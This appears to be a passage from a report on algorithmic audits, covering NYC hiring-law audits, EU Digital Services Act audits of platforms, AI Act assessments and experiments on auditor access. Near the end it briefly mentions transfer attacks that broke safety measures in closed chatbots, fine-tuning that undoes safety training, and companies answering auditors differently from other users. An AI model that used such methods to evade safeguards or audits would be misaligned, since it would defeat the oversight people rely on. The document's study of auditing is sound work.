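Several publications accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit, according to The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021). HireVue replied that it had been transparent because anyone could read the report. But a critic whose article Low (2021) reposted had to agree not to share the report before downloading it, and so could not quote the passages that contradicted the press release. The critic also objected that ORCAA had not examined facial analysis or predictions of job performance, the features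 that had drawn most criticism. EPIC, a privacy group, had earlier filed a complaint about HireVue's use of facial recognition and secret algorithms (*In re HireVue*).

HireVue had begun removing facial features from its models before the audit, and was still removing them from older models as each came up for annual review. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reported the chief executive's estimate that only about 20% of customers used automated scoring. ORCAA had therefore examined one application of a feature that most customers did not use. It stated this limited scope on the first page of its report, but people who read only the press release did not see it.

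### What vendors wanted from the city

New York City's council was already considering a bill on hiring software. Maurer (2020), in *New York City Considers Regulating AI Hiring Tools*, described a version that would have required vendors to provide bias audits before selling their products. In November 2021 the council voted 38 to 4, according to the trade association CDIA, for a version that put the duty on employers instead. This version became Local Law 144.

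pymetrics lobbied for the law. Insurance Journal (2021) pointed out that it favoured firms like pymetrics that already published fairness audits. That is a commercial motive, but it doesn't show that Polli was insincere in calling for more transparency. Both supporters and critics expected others to copy the city. Supporters compared the law to New York's rule on calorie counts in chain restaurants, which Fortune (2021) noted had become a national model. Critics feared that federal lawmakers would adopt a weak standard.

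The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then had to write detailed rules, which it revised twice. Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 public comments on the last draft. Thirteen came from civil society organisations, seven from developers and three from hiring platforms. Labour unions and other workers' groups were poorly represented. Vendors asked for narrower definitions, more exceptions and more control over the audits.

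The most important argument was over which software the law covered. The final rules apply to software used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Software meets this test only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including those of people. Civil society groups warned that employers would use this definition to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the "substantially assist" test, as industry commenters had wanted.

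Groves and colleagues blame lobbying for the narrow definition, and some of their interviewees who knew how the law was drafted agreed. The comments are good evidence that vendors asked for a narrow law and got one, but not of why the city decided as it did. The city did reject a platform's suggestion that companies use internal teams instead of independent auditors. Lobbying probably doesn't explain why the law came to regulate employers instead of vendors. Groves and colleagues attribute that change mainly to jurisdiction, because few vendors are based in New York City.

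### What the law requires

Since July 2023, an employer may use covered software for a job in New York City only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the software at least ten days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group in the EEOC's categories, and each combination of the two. The law thus covers the combined groups that the pymetrics audit had excluded. In other ways it requires much less than pymetrics allowed:

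| | pymetrics, 2020 | HireVue, 2020 | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions the audit | Vendor | Vendor | Employer, though vendors may too |
| Groups compared | Sex; race | Sex; age; race | Sex; race; sex and race combined |
| Main evidence | Code, data and staff procedures | Interviews and company documents | Records of selections or scores |
| Minimum impact ratio | 0.8 | 0.8, with a significance test | None |

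Some software gives each applicant a score and leaves the employer to choose the cut-off. For these products, the auditor replaces selection rates with the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. Employers rarely hire the top half, so the result can mislead. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

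Employers may also rely on data pooled from several users of the same software. Suppose one company selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Each company has an impact ratio of 0.60 for the sex it selected less often. Together they selected 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the pooled ratio is 1.0. An auditor may use test data if there are too few real records, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that employers can also exclude periods of past data if they disclose doing so, and that the rules let the auditor decide what evidence to collect.

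The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can post a ratio of 0.40 and go on using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply. Nine of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed brought up the four-fifths rule, which auditors described as a flawed target that their clients expected them to address. This older guideline still mattered in practice, even though the new law does not require employers to meet it, because they feared federal enforcement.

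The city's rules don't require audits to cover age, disability or religion. Disability data would be hard to collect, since employers often don't ask about it. Leaving out age is harder to excuse, because ORCAA reported that HireVue was already testing for age bias before the 2020 audit. The EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants, a fault that an audit meeting only the city's requirements would not have looked for.

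### A search of 391 employers

Five months after the law took effect, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers' websites for the audits (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

The search can't show how many of the 95% of employers for which the students found no report were breaking the law. An employer might use no such software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have posted the report somewhere the students did not find, sent its notices by email, or commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the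 employers that comply but cannot tell which of the rest are violating the law.

The definition makes the problem worse because it depends on how people use a score as well as on the software. Two employers can rank the same applicants with the same product. If one gives the score more weight than anything else and the other treats it as equal to a manager's opinion, only the first needs an audit. Applicants can't tell which kind of employer they are applying to, and they have no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

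A missing report is therefore very weak evidence that any single employer broke the law. Across all 391 employers, though, the missing reports show that job seekers could not rely on the law to inform them, whatever the reasons. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the study, concluded that applicants can't be expected to find or use the audits. Finding out how many employers are breaking the law would require the power to ask each one what software it uses and how.

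Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine for a year of daily violations is $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a posted audit could give plaintiffs evidence. This may help explain why the published results look so good. The students found 13 distinct reports from 18 employers, and 96% of the 386 impact ratios in them were above 0.8. If employers with bad results tend not to publish, we can infer little from that figure about hiring software in general.

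### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year gathering every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 96% that Wright and colleagues found, because the two studies used different samples and units of counting. A report may contain dozens of ratios, so many audits will have a low one even if low ratios are rare.

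In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race, and the impact ratios excluded them. Suppose a program selected 45% of men and 40 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.89, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the program rejected them, the women's selection rate would fall to 40 out of 150 and the ratio to 0.59. If the program had instead selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.33.

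When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that putting everyone with missing data into one group is unrealistic. When they assumed instead that these applicants were distributed like those with known data, the share fell to 28%. That share is still too high for a reader to rely on a published ratio of 0.85.

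Some audits had little connection to real hiring. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in one case the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. HireVue audits posted by JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses, which the rules on pooling data may allow. An applicant to JetBlue could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from JetBlue.

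Companies nevertheless drew confident conclusions from audits. In its public summary of a later audit of pymetrics assessments, Harver said they "meet the required standards for fairness". Harver may have been referring to New York City's requirements, but those set no fairness standard.

The audits are also hard to track over time. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

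### How auditors worked under the law

Groves and colleagues invited 42 auditors and other specialists and interviewed 17 of them between July 2023 and January 2024. Some auditors with published reports declined, so the interviews may not represent the whole field, but they explain some odd features of the published audits.

New York City's law makes employers responsible for the audit, but vendors often hold the data. Auditors said that some vendors refused to release it and that non-disclosure agreements also hindered access. One auditor called the vendor the "only adversarial" party and had to be aggressive to get what the audit needed. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily select records that would give "stellar results". The rules gave little guidance on sampling that would prevent this.

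When applicants' race or sex was unknown, some auditors guessed it from the applicants' names, although the rules prohibit this. One client with no data on gender assumed its applicants were half men and half women, like the US population. Other clients believed they could not be biased if they had never collected such data.

The interviewees also disagreed about who counts as an auditor and what the job involves, even as a profession was forming around the law. Some employers had another department do the audit and called it independent. Some auditors advised their clients on how to improve, while others thought auditors should never give such advice. Two interviewees rejected the title of auditor and sold help with preparing for audits, which they found more profitable.

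Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but thought it was ineffective. One compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. An auditor credited the law with getting clients to document their AI systems and discuss them internally, a benefit that job applicants can't see.

### The Comptroller checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

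The most detailed summary is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and called the city's 311 information line posing as complainants. Most of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company blog post and a weaker source, reports that three of the twelve calls were routed correctly and that there were two real complaints in two years.

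The Comptroller's staff also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the department had found almost nothing wrong. The potential violations, which nobody has fully investigated, involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted results. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the review provided little information about the much larger number that had published nothing.

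Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the department did have this power but rarely used it. The power matters because few people complain, and applicants who don't know that software scored their applications wouldn't know to complain.

The department disputed that there was evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to keep better records of complaints, check that companies renew their audits each year, and seek technical help from the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations.

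### Changes in 2026 and other jurisdictions

These promises concern enforcement. None of the recommendations that Timko and Schmidt describe would add age to the required groups, set a pass mark, or replace the above-median calculation. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Its findings could lead to amendments, but the study itself does not change the audit. The audit's design has stayed the same since researchers published its main faults in 2024 and 2025, but it is too early to tell whether the city is unable to change it or just slow.

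The city's format spread to companies that weren't required to use it. In January 2023, HireVue (2023) announced that it had hired DCI to audit its algorithms according to the city's proposed rules. Of the 19 audits that Groves and colleagues found in the law's first months, five came from vendors, which the law doesn't require to publish anything. Vendors can show such audits to customers, and the rules on pooled data let employers reuse some of the results.

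Colorado and Illinois have not simply copied New York City's law. Colorado's rules against algorithmic bias in insurance, in force since November 2023, don't require independent audits. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois's Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited its discriminatory use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Illinois thus kept New York City's notice requirement but banned discriminatory results, which the city had only required employers to publish.

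## European Union: audits required by law before standards were ready

New York City's audit law at least specifies which ratio auditors must calculate. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires outside audits of much vaguer duties, such as assessing the risks that an online platform poses to civic debate and public health. The first audits took place before anyone had agreed how to judge such work. For its AI Act of 2024, the EU instead linked assessments to technical standards, and it postponed the rules when the standards were late.

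### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the DSA requires every online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks how the company meets its duties on illegal posts, advertising, the protection of children and many other matters. Many of these duties concern AI, especially the recommender systems that choose what each user sees. Nineteen services published reports from the first round of audits in late 2024. By 2025 the audit requirement covered 25 services, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), although Temu and XNXX had not published a report by December of that year.

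The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) sets the rules for the audits. The Commission, the EU's executive, also enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. A company must give its auditor access to all the data needed for the audit, and to its computer systems, test environments, premises and staff. pymetrics had agreed to some of this access for one product, but the DSA makes it compulsory.

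For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The auditor must have reasonable assurance for each conclusion, which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level. An auditor who can't reach that level has to explain why. The auditor then combines the conclusions into an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative.

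This rule makes the overall opinion a poor way to compare companies. A company with 60 duties, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, would have about a 2% chance (0.94<sup>60</sup>) of avoiding a negative overall opinion. KPMG found that about 6% of the conclusions in the 2025 reports were negative and that 19 of 23 services had a negative overall opinion.

Companies choose and pay their own auditors, so the campaign group AlgorithmWatch calls these audits "second-party". Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits. KPMG found that 17 of the first reports followed ISAE 3000, the accounting profession's international standard for assurance on subjects other than financial accounts. The exceptions were the reports on Wikipedia and X, formerly Twitter.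 ISAE 3000 covers how to plan the work, gather evidence and word a conclusion, but not what an adequate assessment of risks to an election would contain.

### Criteria taken from the audited company

The delegated regulation directs auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the company already uses to monitor itself. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, illustrates the effect with EY's audit of Facebook. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. EY copied the legal text into its report as the criterion and added a definition where Meta, Facebook's owner, had supplied one. Meta's lowest threshold for "frequently" was seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. An auditor could confirm that Facebook applied this rule every time without asking whether seven was too many.

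EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Outsiders can read this term because the delegated regulation on DSA audits requires auditors to attach their contracts to their reports. They can rarely see the terms when an AI developer hires an assessor.

Holznagel argues that an auditor cannot judge compliance with a law without interpreting it, and that the company's benchmarks should supply only measurements. The regulation's introductory text weakens this argument. Under it, an auditor who finds that a company meets its own benchmark but has remarks about the benchmark should conclude "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance. An auditor who thought seven violations too lenient would thus have official encouragement to pass Facebook anyway.

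The DSA's vaguest duties are in Articles 34 and 35, which require companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, civic debate and public health. Albert read all 19 of the first audit reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedures, looking at whether the company had a written process, had linked each risk to a countermeasure and had its paperwork in order. CERRE's *Evaluating Systemic Risk Management Under the DSA* describes the same focus on processes and policies, and finds the reports too thin and too different from one another to reveal much.

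One of these duties is to assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a "critical impact" on risks. To judge whether a company had actually met this duty, an auditor would have to choose a threshold for "critical" and then check whether the company had launched anything above it. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search instead recommended clearer internal policies on when to do such an assessment, so the companies could set the threshold themselves.

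Numerical benchmarks might not have solved this. When the Commission consulted on its draft regulation, the *Position Statement* from the think tank interface criticised the use of metrics for the probability and severity of systemic risks. It suggested describing the risks through standard scenarios so that readers could compare audits. The first round of audits had neither metrics nor standard scenarios, and Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, concluded that the audits' effectiveness depended on which firm carried them out.

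The audits of recommender systems show that access was not the main obstacle. EY inspected the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender system, which few outsiders ever see, and used them to check that the main parameters matched those YouTube had published. Its report stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, and Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. The delegated regulation requires auditors to test an algorithm only if they have reasonable doubts or think a test necessary. Holznagel considers the published evidence about recommender systems more than enough to raise such doubts.

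### Duties that auditors left out

EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG left out six of TikTok's. The Commission was already investigating both companies, and EY explained that the Commission might hold significant evidence that EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had recommended this approach in a position paper. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all ended the first round of audits without conclusions on systemic risk.

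Unseen evidence makes it hard for an auditor to give a high level of assurance, and the regulation allows for cases where an auditor can't do so. But a regulator can hold evidence about any company that the auditor hasn't seen, so auditors who applied this reasoning to every audit could conclude very little. EY also reported that Meta had cooperated fully. Albert suggests that EY's unstated reason for not giving a conclusion was fear of liability if the Commission later disagreed. Whatever the reason, readers didn't get the auditor's judgement on the duties where the regulator most doubted Meta's compliance.

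X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the coalition's advice. Its *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) criticised X's handling of systemic risks, although the Commission had opened an investigation into this in December 2023. FTI found that X had not properly assessed its recommender systems. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X treated this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI wanted it to assess the policy as a possible source of risk too. According to Albert, FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on the systemic-risk duties.

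### X's audit compared with the Commission's decision

An auditor who declines to conclude can't be proved wrong, so FTI's audit is the most useful one to test. In the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the Commission found that X had broken three of the DSA's rules, and it fined the company €120 million. FTI's summary of findings had dealt with the same three subjects sixteen months earlier:

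| Subject | FTI Consulting, August 2024 | European Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive design | X had no established process for finding deceptive designs | X's "verified" checkmark deceived users |
| Public archive of advertisements | X complied, but searching was impractical | The archive was neither searchable nor reliable enough, and its API did not work |
| Data for researchers | X was prepared to share data through regulators, but nobody had asked yet | X obstructed researchers' access to public data |

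FTI had noticed a weakness in design, but in its summary it criticised X's procedures, whereas the Commission judged the checkmark itself. The summary also discussed researchers' formal requests through regulators, while the Commission examined how X treated researchers who applied to X directly.

FTI and the Commission disagreed about X's archive of advertisements. FTI concluded that the archive was public and contained the required information. The Commission found that a user could search for only one advertiser in one country at a time, and that X had deliberately delayed each report by 200 seconds. When the Commission's staff bypassed the delay, the reports arrived in 15 seconds without errors.

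The archive also seemed to be missing many advertisements. A researcher at the French institute ISC-PIF had collected 31,362 advertisements that X showed to 151 users in France, and looked for some of them in the archive. In a sample from large advertisers, the archive returned 5,768 of 11,045 advertisements, or 52.2%. In a random sample of 250, it returned 58%.

X argued in its defence that its auditor, FTI, had given the archive a positive conclusion. The Commission replied that an audit informs its work but does not bind it, and that it need not accept the result "at face-value". It also cited a passage deep in FTI's report saying that the auditors had received an error message when they tried to use the archive's API, which the DSA requires. In the Commission's view, this alone indicated a violation, but FTI had still concluded that X complied.

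The outside researchers had no access to X's staff or internal systems, but they came closer to the Commission's conclusion than the auditor did because they tried to use the archive for its intended purpose. The Mozilla Foundation and CheckFirst published a stress test of platforms' archives in April 2024, and ISC-PIF's study appeared in May. FTI worked on its audit until late August, so it could have used both.

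This comparison is limited because the Commission's decision is the regulator's reading of the law, which the EU's courts can review. The decision also covers only a few of the many duties that FTI examined. It doesn't cover the systemic risks on which FTI was most critical, which the Commission was still investigating in December 2025. The case shows that an auditor can pass something under the DSA that the regulator later condemns, but not how often that happens.

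### A new auditor and a second round

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, a member of the industry coalition, for the second round. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) describes the scope as all "applicable and auditable" obligations. BDO reached no conclusion on the duties that the Commission was investigating, so the second round produced no findings that followed up on FTI's criticisms.

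Albert sees this as a company replacing an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. The sequence fits that explanation but doesn't prove the motive. The DSA allows companies to change auditors, and some other EU rules require them to, so that auditors don't grow too close to their clients. Of the 19 services that had completed two rounds, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

KPMG compared the two rounds of reports. It is itself a DSA auditor, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work. These are the shares of conclusions on individual duties:

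| Conclusion | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Some details suggest the companies may have improved. In 2024, 13% to 25% of conclusions on recommender system duties were negative, depending on the duty, and in 2025 none were. Auditors still complained that companies explained too little about how much weight their algorithms give each factor.

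But part of the improvement may come from changes in the auditing. KPMG found no negative conclusions for X in 2025, after a highly critical first audit, but this must be partly because BDO gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024, and a year later, with the same auditor, it had the highest share of negative conclusions of any service. Either its compliance had fallen sharply or the auditor had become much stricter, and it is impossible to tell which from the percentages.

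Auditors became a little more willing to give negative conclusions about systemic risk. On the duty to reduce such risks, 30% of the 2025 conclusions were positive, 43% were positive with comments and 9% were negative. In 17% of cases the auditor reached no conclusion. X received no negative conclusions that year, so the 9% must have gone to other companies, none of which had received one on this duty in the first round.

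### Most high-risk AI needs no outside assessor

The AI Act relies much less on outside auditors than the DSA does. It classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems with listed uses in eight areas, including biometrics, hiring, education and policing. The second is AI in products, such as medical devices, for which older EU safety laws already require an outside check. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

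People often claim that every high-risk system must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do such checks. Verma and colleagues, for example, list high-risk uses such as hiring and education, and write that notified bodies are responsible for evaluating these systems before deployment. Elsewhere in the same chapter they limit the role of notified bodies to certain cases, which is closer to the law. Article 43 of the Act divides the work like this:

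| High-risk system | Who does the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Seven of the eight listed areas, including hiring, education and policing | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if those standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body, or a public authority for systems used by police and immigration services |
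| AI in products that already need an outside check | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, usually a notified body |

A provider that assesses itself must verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, that its technical documentation shows the AI system meets the requirements, and that its development process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles sold in the EU. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, so a buyer who sees no number can infer that nobody outside the company assessed the product.

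For hiring software, New York City requires an independent auditor but little more than impact ratios in the audit. The EU's requirements cover far more of the system, including its data and the people who oversee it, but the provider can judge for itself whether it meets them. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas.

When a notified body does take part, it has good access by the standards of earlier AI audits. The Act lets it examine the training and test data and ask for more tests. It can also inspect the model and its parameters (white-box access), but only if it gives reasons for its request and every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient.

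### Late standards and new dates

Requirements such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" are too general to check directly. The AI Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows such a standard, its system is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. Standards matter even for self-assessment, because without one a provider has to decide for itself what "appropriate" means, and a regulator may later disagree.

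In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their committees had to start before the EU had settled the text of the Act. They also could not simply adopt existing international standards, because many of these had a different purpose. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, whereas the Act requires an AI product to be safe for the people it affects and to respect their rights. Standards bodies also work by consensus, so national delegations, companies and other groups had to agree on questions such as how to test for discrimination. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedures to speed up the work.

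In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, giving the missing standards as a main reason. Under the new timetable, the rules apply to systems in the eight listed areas from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The delay gives providers time to work from finished standards, but job applicants and students will wait 16 more months for any assessment of the systems that rank or grade them.

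### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, companies have had to evaluate models that may pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, but the Act does not require them to use outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show how they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

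Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model in addition to its own tests. These evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models and adequate protection for confidential information. There are two exceptions:

- The company can show that the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the Code's risk assessment or meets its other conditions for a safe comparison.
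- The company has searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none.

In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. It must also justify to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, why its report includes no outside evaluation. The exception accounts for the shortage of qualified evaluators. But the company runs the search and judges the candidates, so the AI Office would have to examine the company's reasons closely.

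After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model falls under the first exception. These evaluators get more access than customers do, but access through an API is enough, so a company can comply without letting them see the inside of the model.

These rules cover evaluations rather than audits, because under the Code the company itself sets the limit on acceptable risk in advance and then decides whether the results fall within it.

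### How mature the methods are

The standards bodies had no settled audit practice to draw on. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, published in August 2026, reviews one type of audit, the system integration audit, which examines how an AI component works with other software, other AI systems and the people who use it. Testing a medical model alone, for instance, would not reveal that a hospital's software sends it badly formatted patient records.

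The review screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. These contained more than 28 approaches, including checklists, scorecards, simulations and software plug-ins. The audits set out to assess 33 qualities in total, and one audit listed 18. Technical performance was the most common, covered by 69% of the documents. The qualities most specific to integration were rare. Compatibility (whether the connected parts work properly together) appeared in 10.3% of the documents, and oversight (whether someone has clear authority over decisions) in 6.9%. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

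Such variety is normal in a young field and could be useful if researchers were comparing the approaches in practice, but mostly they were not. The roughly two-thirds that were only concepts or proposals provided no evidence of whether their method finds faults in a working system.

The review may overstate how disordered auditing was in 2026. Its search ended in November 2024, so it missed nearly everything auditors learned from the published DSA reports. It also relied mainly on academic databases and left out standards from ISO and the engineering body IEEE, which may partly explain why it found so few references to standards. It is good evidence that researchers had not agreed on a method when the EU was writing its rules, but weaker evidence of what commercial auditors do now.

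### Weak habits or useful experience

Holznagel warned in June 2025 against letting the inadequate first audits shape the standards for later ones. At least one practice has already spread, that of not judging duties under investigation. The industry coalition recommended this to its members in writing, and EY and KPMG followed the advice in the first round. BDO did the same for X in September 2025, after Holznagel had published a detailed case against it. The written advice and shared membership make copying much more likely than coincidence. Albert found in December 2025 that the Commission had not formally addressed the practice.

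There is also a good case for starting audits before standards exist. Nobody outside Meta knew how it defined "frequently" until the audit report revealed it, and a regulator can't correct a benchmark it has never seen. Auditors can also discover where a law is unclear. FTI found that X removed a post in the country where a user had reported it as illegal, without checking whether it was illegal elsewhere in the EU, and concluded that the Commission needed to say what it expected. The first auditors also had to improvise on protecting children online. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on the subject, which KPMG expects to become the main benchmark for that duty. KPMG does not show that the audits prompted the guidelines, but later auditors will have a firmer benchmark than a company's own definition.

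Postponing the AI Act's assessment requirements makes bad early habits less likely, but it also delays practical experience with the assessments. Even after December 2027, outsiders will learn little from most of them, because providers will carry them out themselves and the Act does not require providers to publish the details.

Later audits seem to improve when the regulator turns experience from early ones into specific requirements. An upcoming audit of X will test this. In July 2026, X agreed to repair its advertising archive and give researchers better access to data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit of them. The auditor will check X's work against a list of promised improvements, and X will have to carry out any recommendations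 in full, which it refused to do after FTI's audit. The Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, still judged X's audit arrangements insufficient. The Commission clarified several points in response and accepted the plan.

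## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

The EU's AI Act lets a notified body inspect a model's internals only after other methods have fallen short, and the Code of Practice accepts testing through an API. Whether these limits do harm depends on how much an auditor misses without deeper access. Researchers first addressed this question through argument, and since 2025 they have been running experiments to test it.

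### The argument against black-box audits

In their 2024 paper, Casper and colleagues started from the premise that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but no finite number of clean results can prove that the fault is absent.

Their example is a chatbot that might slant its answers to suit the user's politics. A black-box auditor can hold many conversations and look for slanted replies. A white-box auditor can also check whether the model's activations differ between users who call themselves conservative and those who call themselves liberal. If a program trained to identify the user's politics from the activations fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics. That is better evidence than even a large number of neutral replies, although the program may be too weak to detect the difference.

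White-box access has other uses. An auditor can use gradients to calculate which inputs will make the model fail, instead of guessing. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, by using models whose weights they could access and then trying the attacks on the closed models. An auditor who can train the model further can look for abilities that the developer suppressed, since training on a small number of harmful examples can undo nearly all of a model's safety training. Researchers with access to training data have found child-abuse material in widely used datasets that others had overlooked.

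Casper and colleagues surveyed other people's experiments and did not compare auditors with different levels of access. Most of those experiments were about attacking or interpreting a model, which is only part of an auditor's job. They also concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

The paper warns that black-box audits could become the norm and explains how. Without deeper access, outside researchers struggle to improve the methods that depend on it. While those methods are poor, companies and lawmakers see little benefit in granting it.

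*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but also describes its advantages. Black-box access exposes less of the company's property, it works the same way on any kind of model, and its results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee holds only if the company answers an auditor's queries the way it answers everyone else's. Sarah Cen, one of the paper's two authors, later helped test what happens when a company answers auditors differently.

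### Varying access, data and computing power together

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, pointed out that the debate about access had left out an auditor's other resources. They varied how far into the model the auditor can see, how many queries the auditor can make, and how large a program the auditor uses to analyse the responses.

The researchers first chose something for the auditor to find out, such as whether a chatbot's reply is a lie, and a measure of how well the auditor does. They then built an automated auditor, which they call a probe, a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor is allowed to see and produces a verdict. They trained the probe on examples with known answers and scored it on examples it had not seen.

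Next they chose several levels of each resource and trained a new probe for every combination, such as 100 queries, the reply text only, and a probe with 2,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices, because luck could skew a single run.

Finally, they drew level curves, each joining the combinations of access and number of queries that give the same score. If many queries with little access and few queries with more access lie on the same curve, the auditor can trade one resource for the other. If extra queries never move the auditor to a better curve, they don't help that audit.

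The scale for access starts with the model's answer alone. The next level adds a raw score or word probabilities, which show how confident the model was. Further levels add the activations of the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between a network's input and its output, starting with the layers nearest the output.

### Fairness gaps

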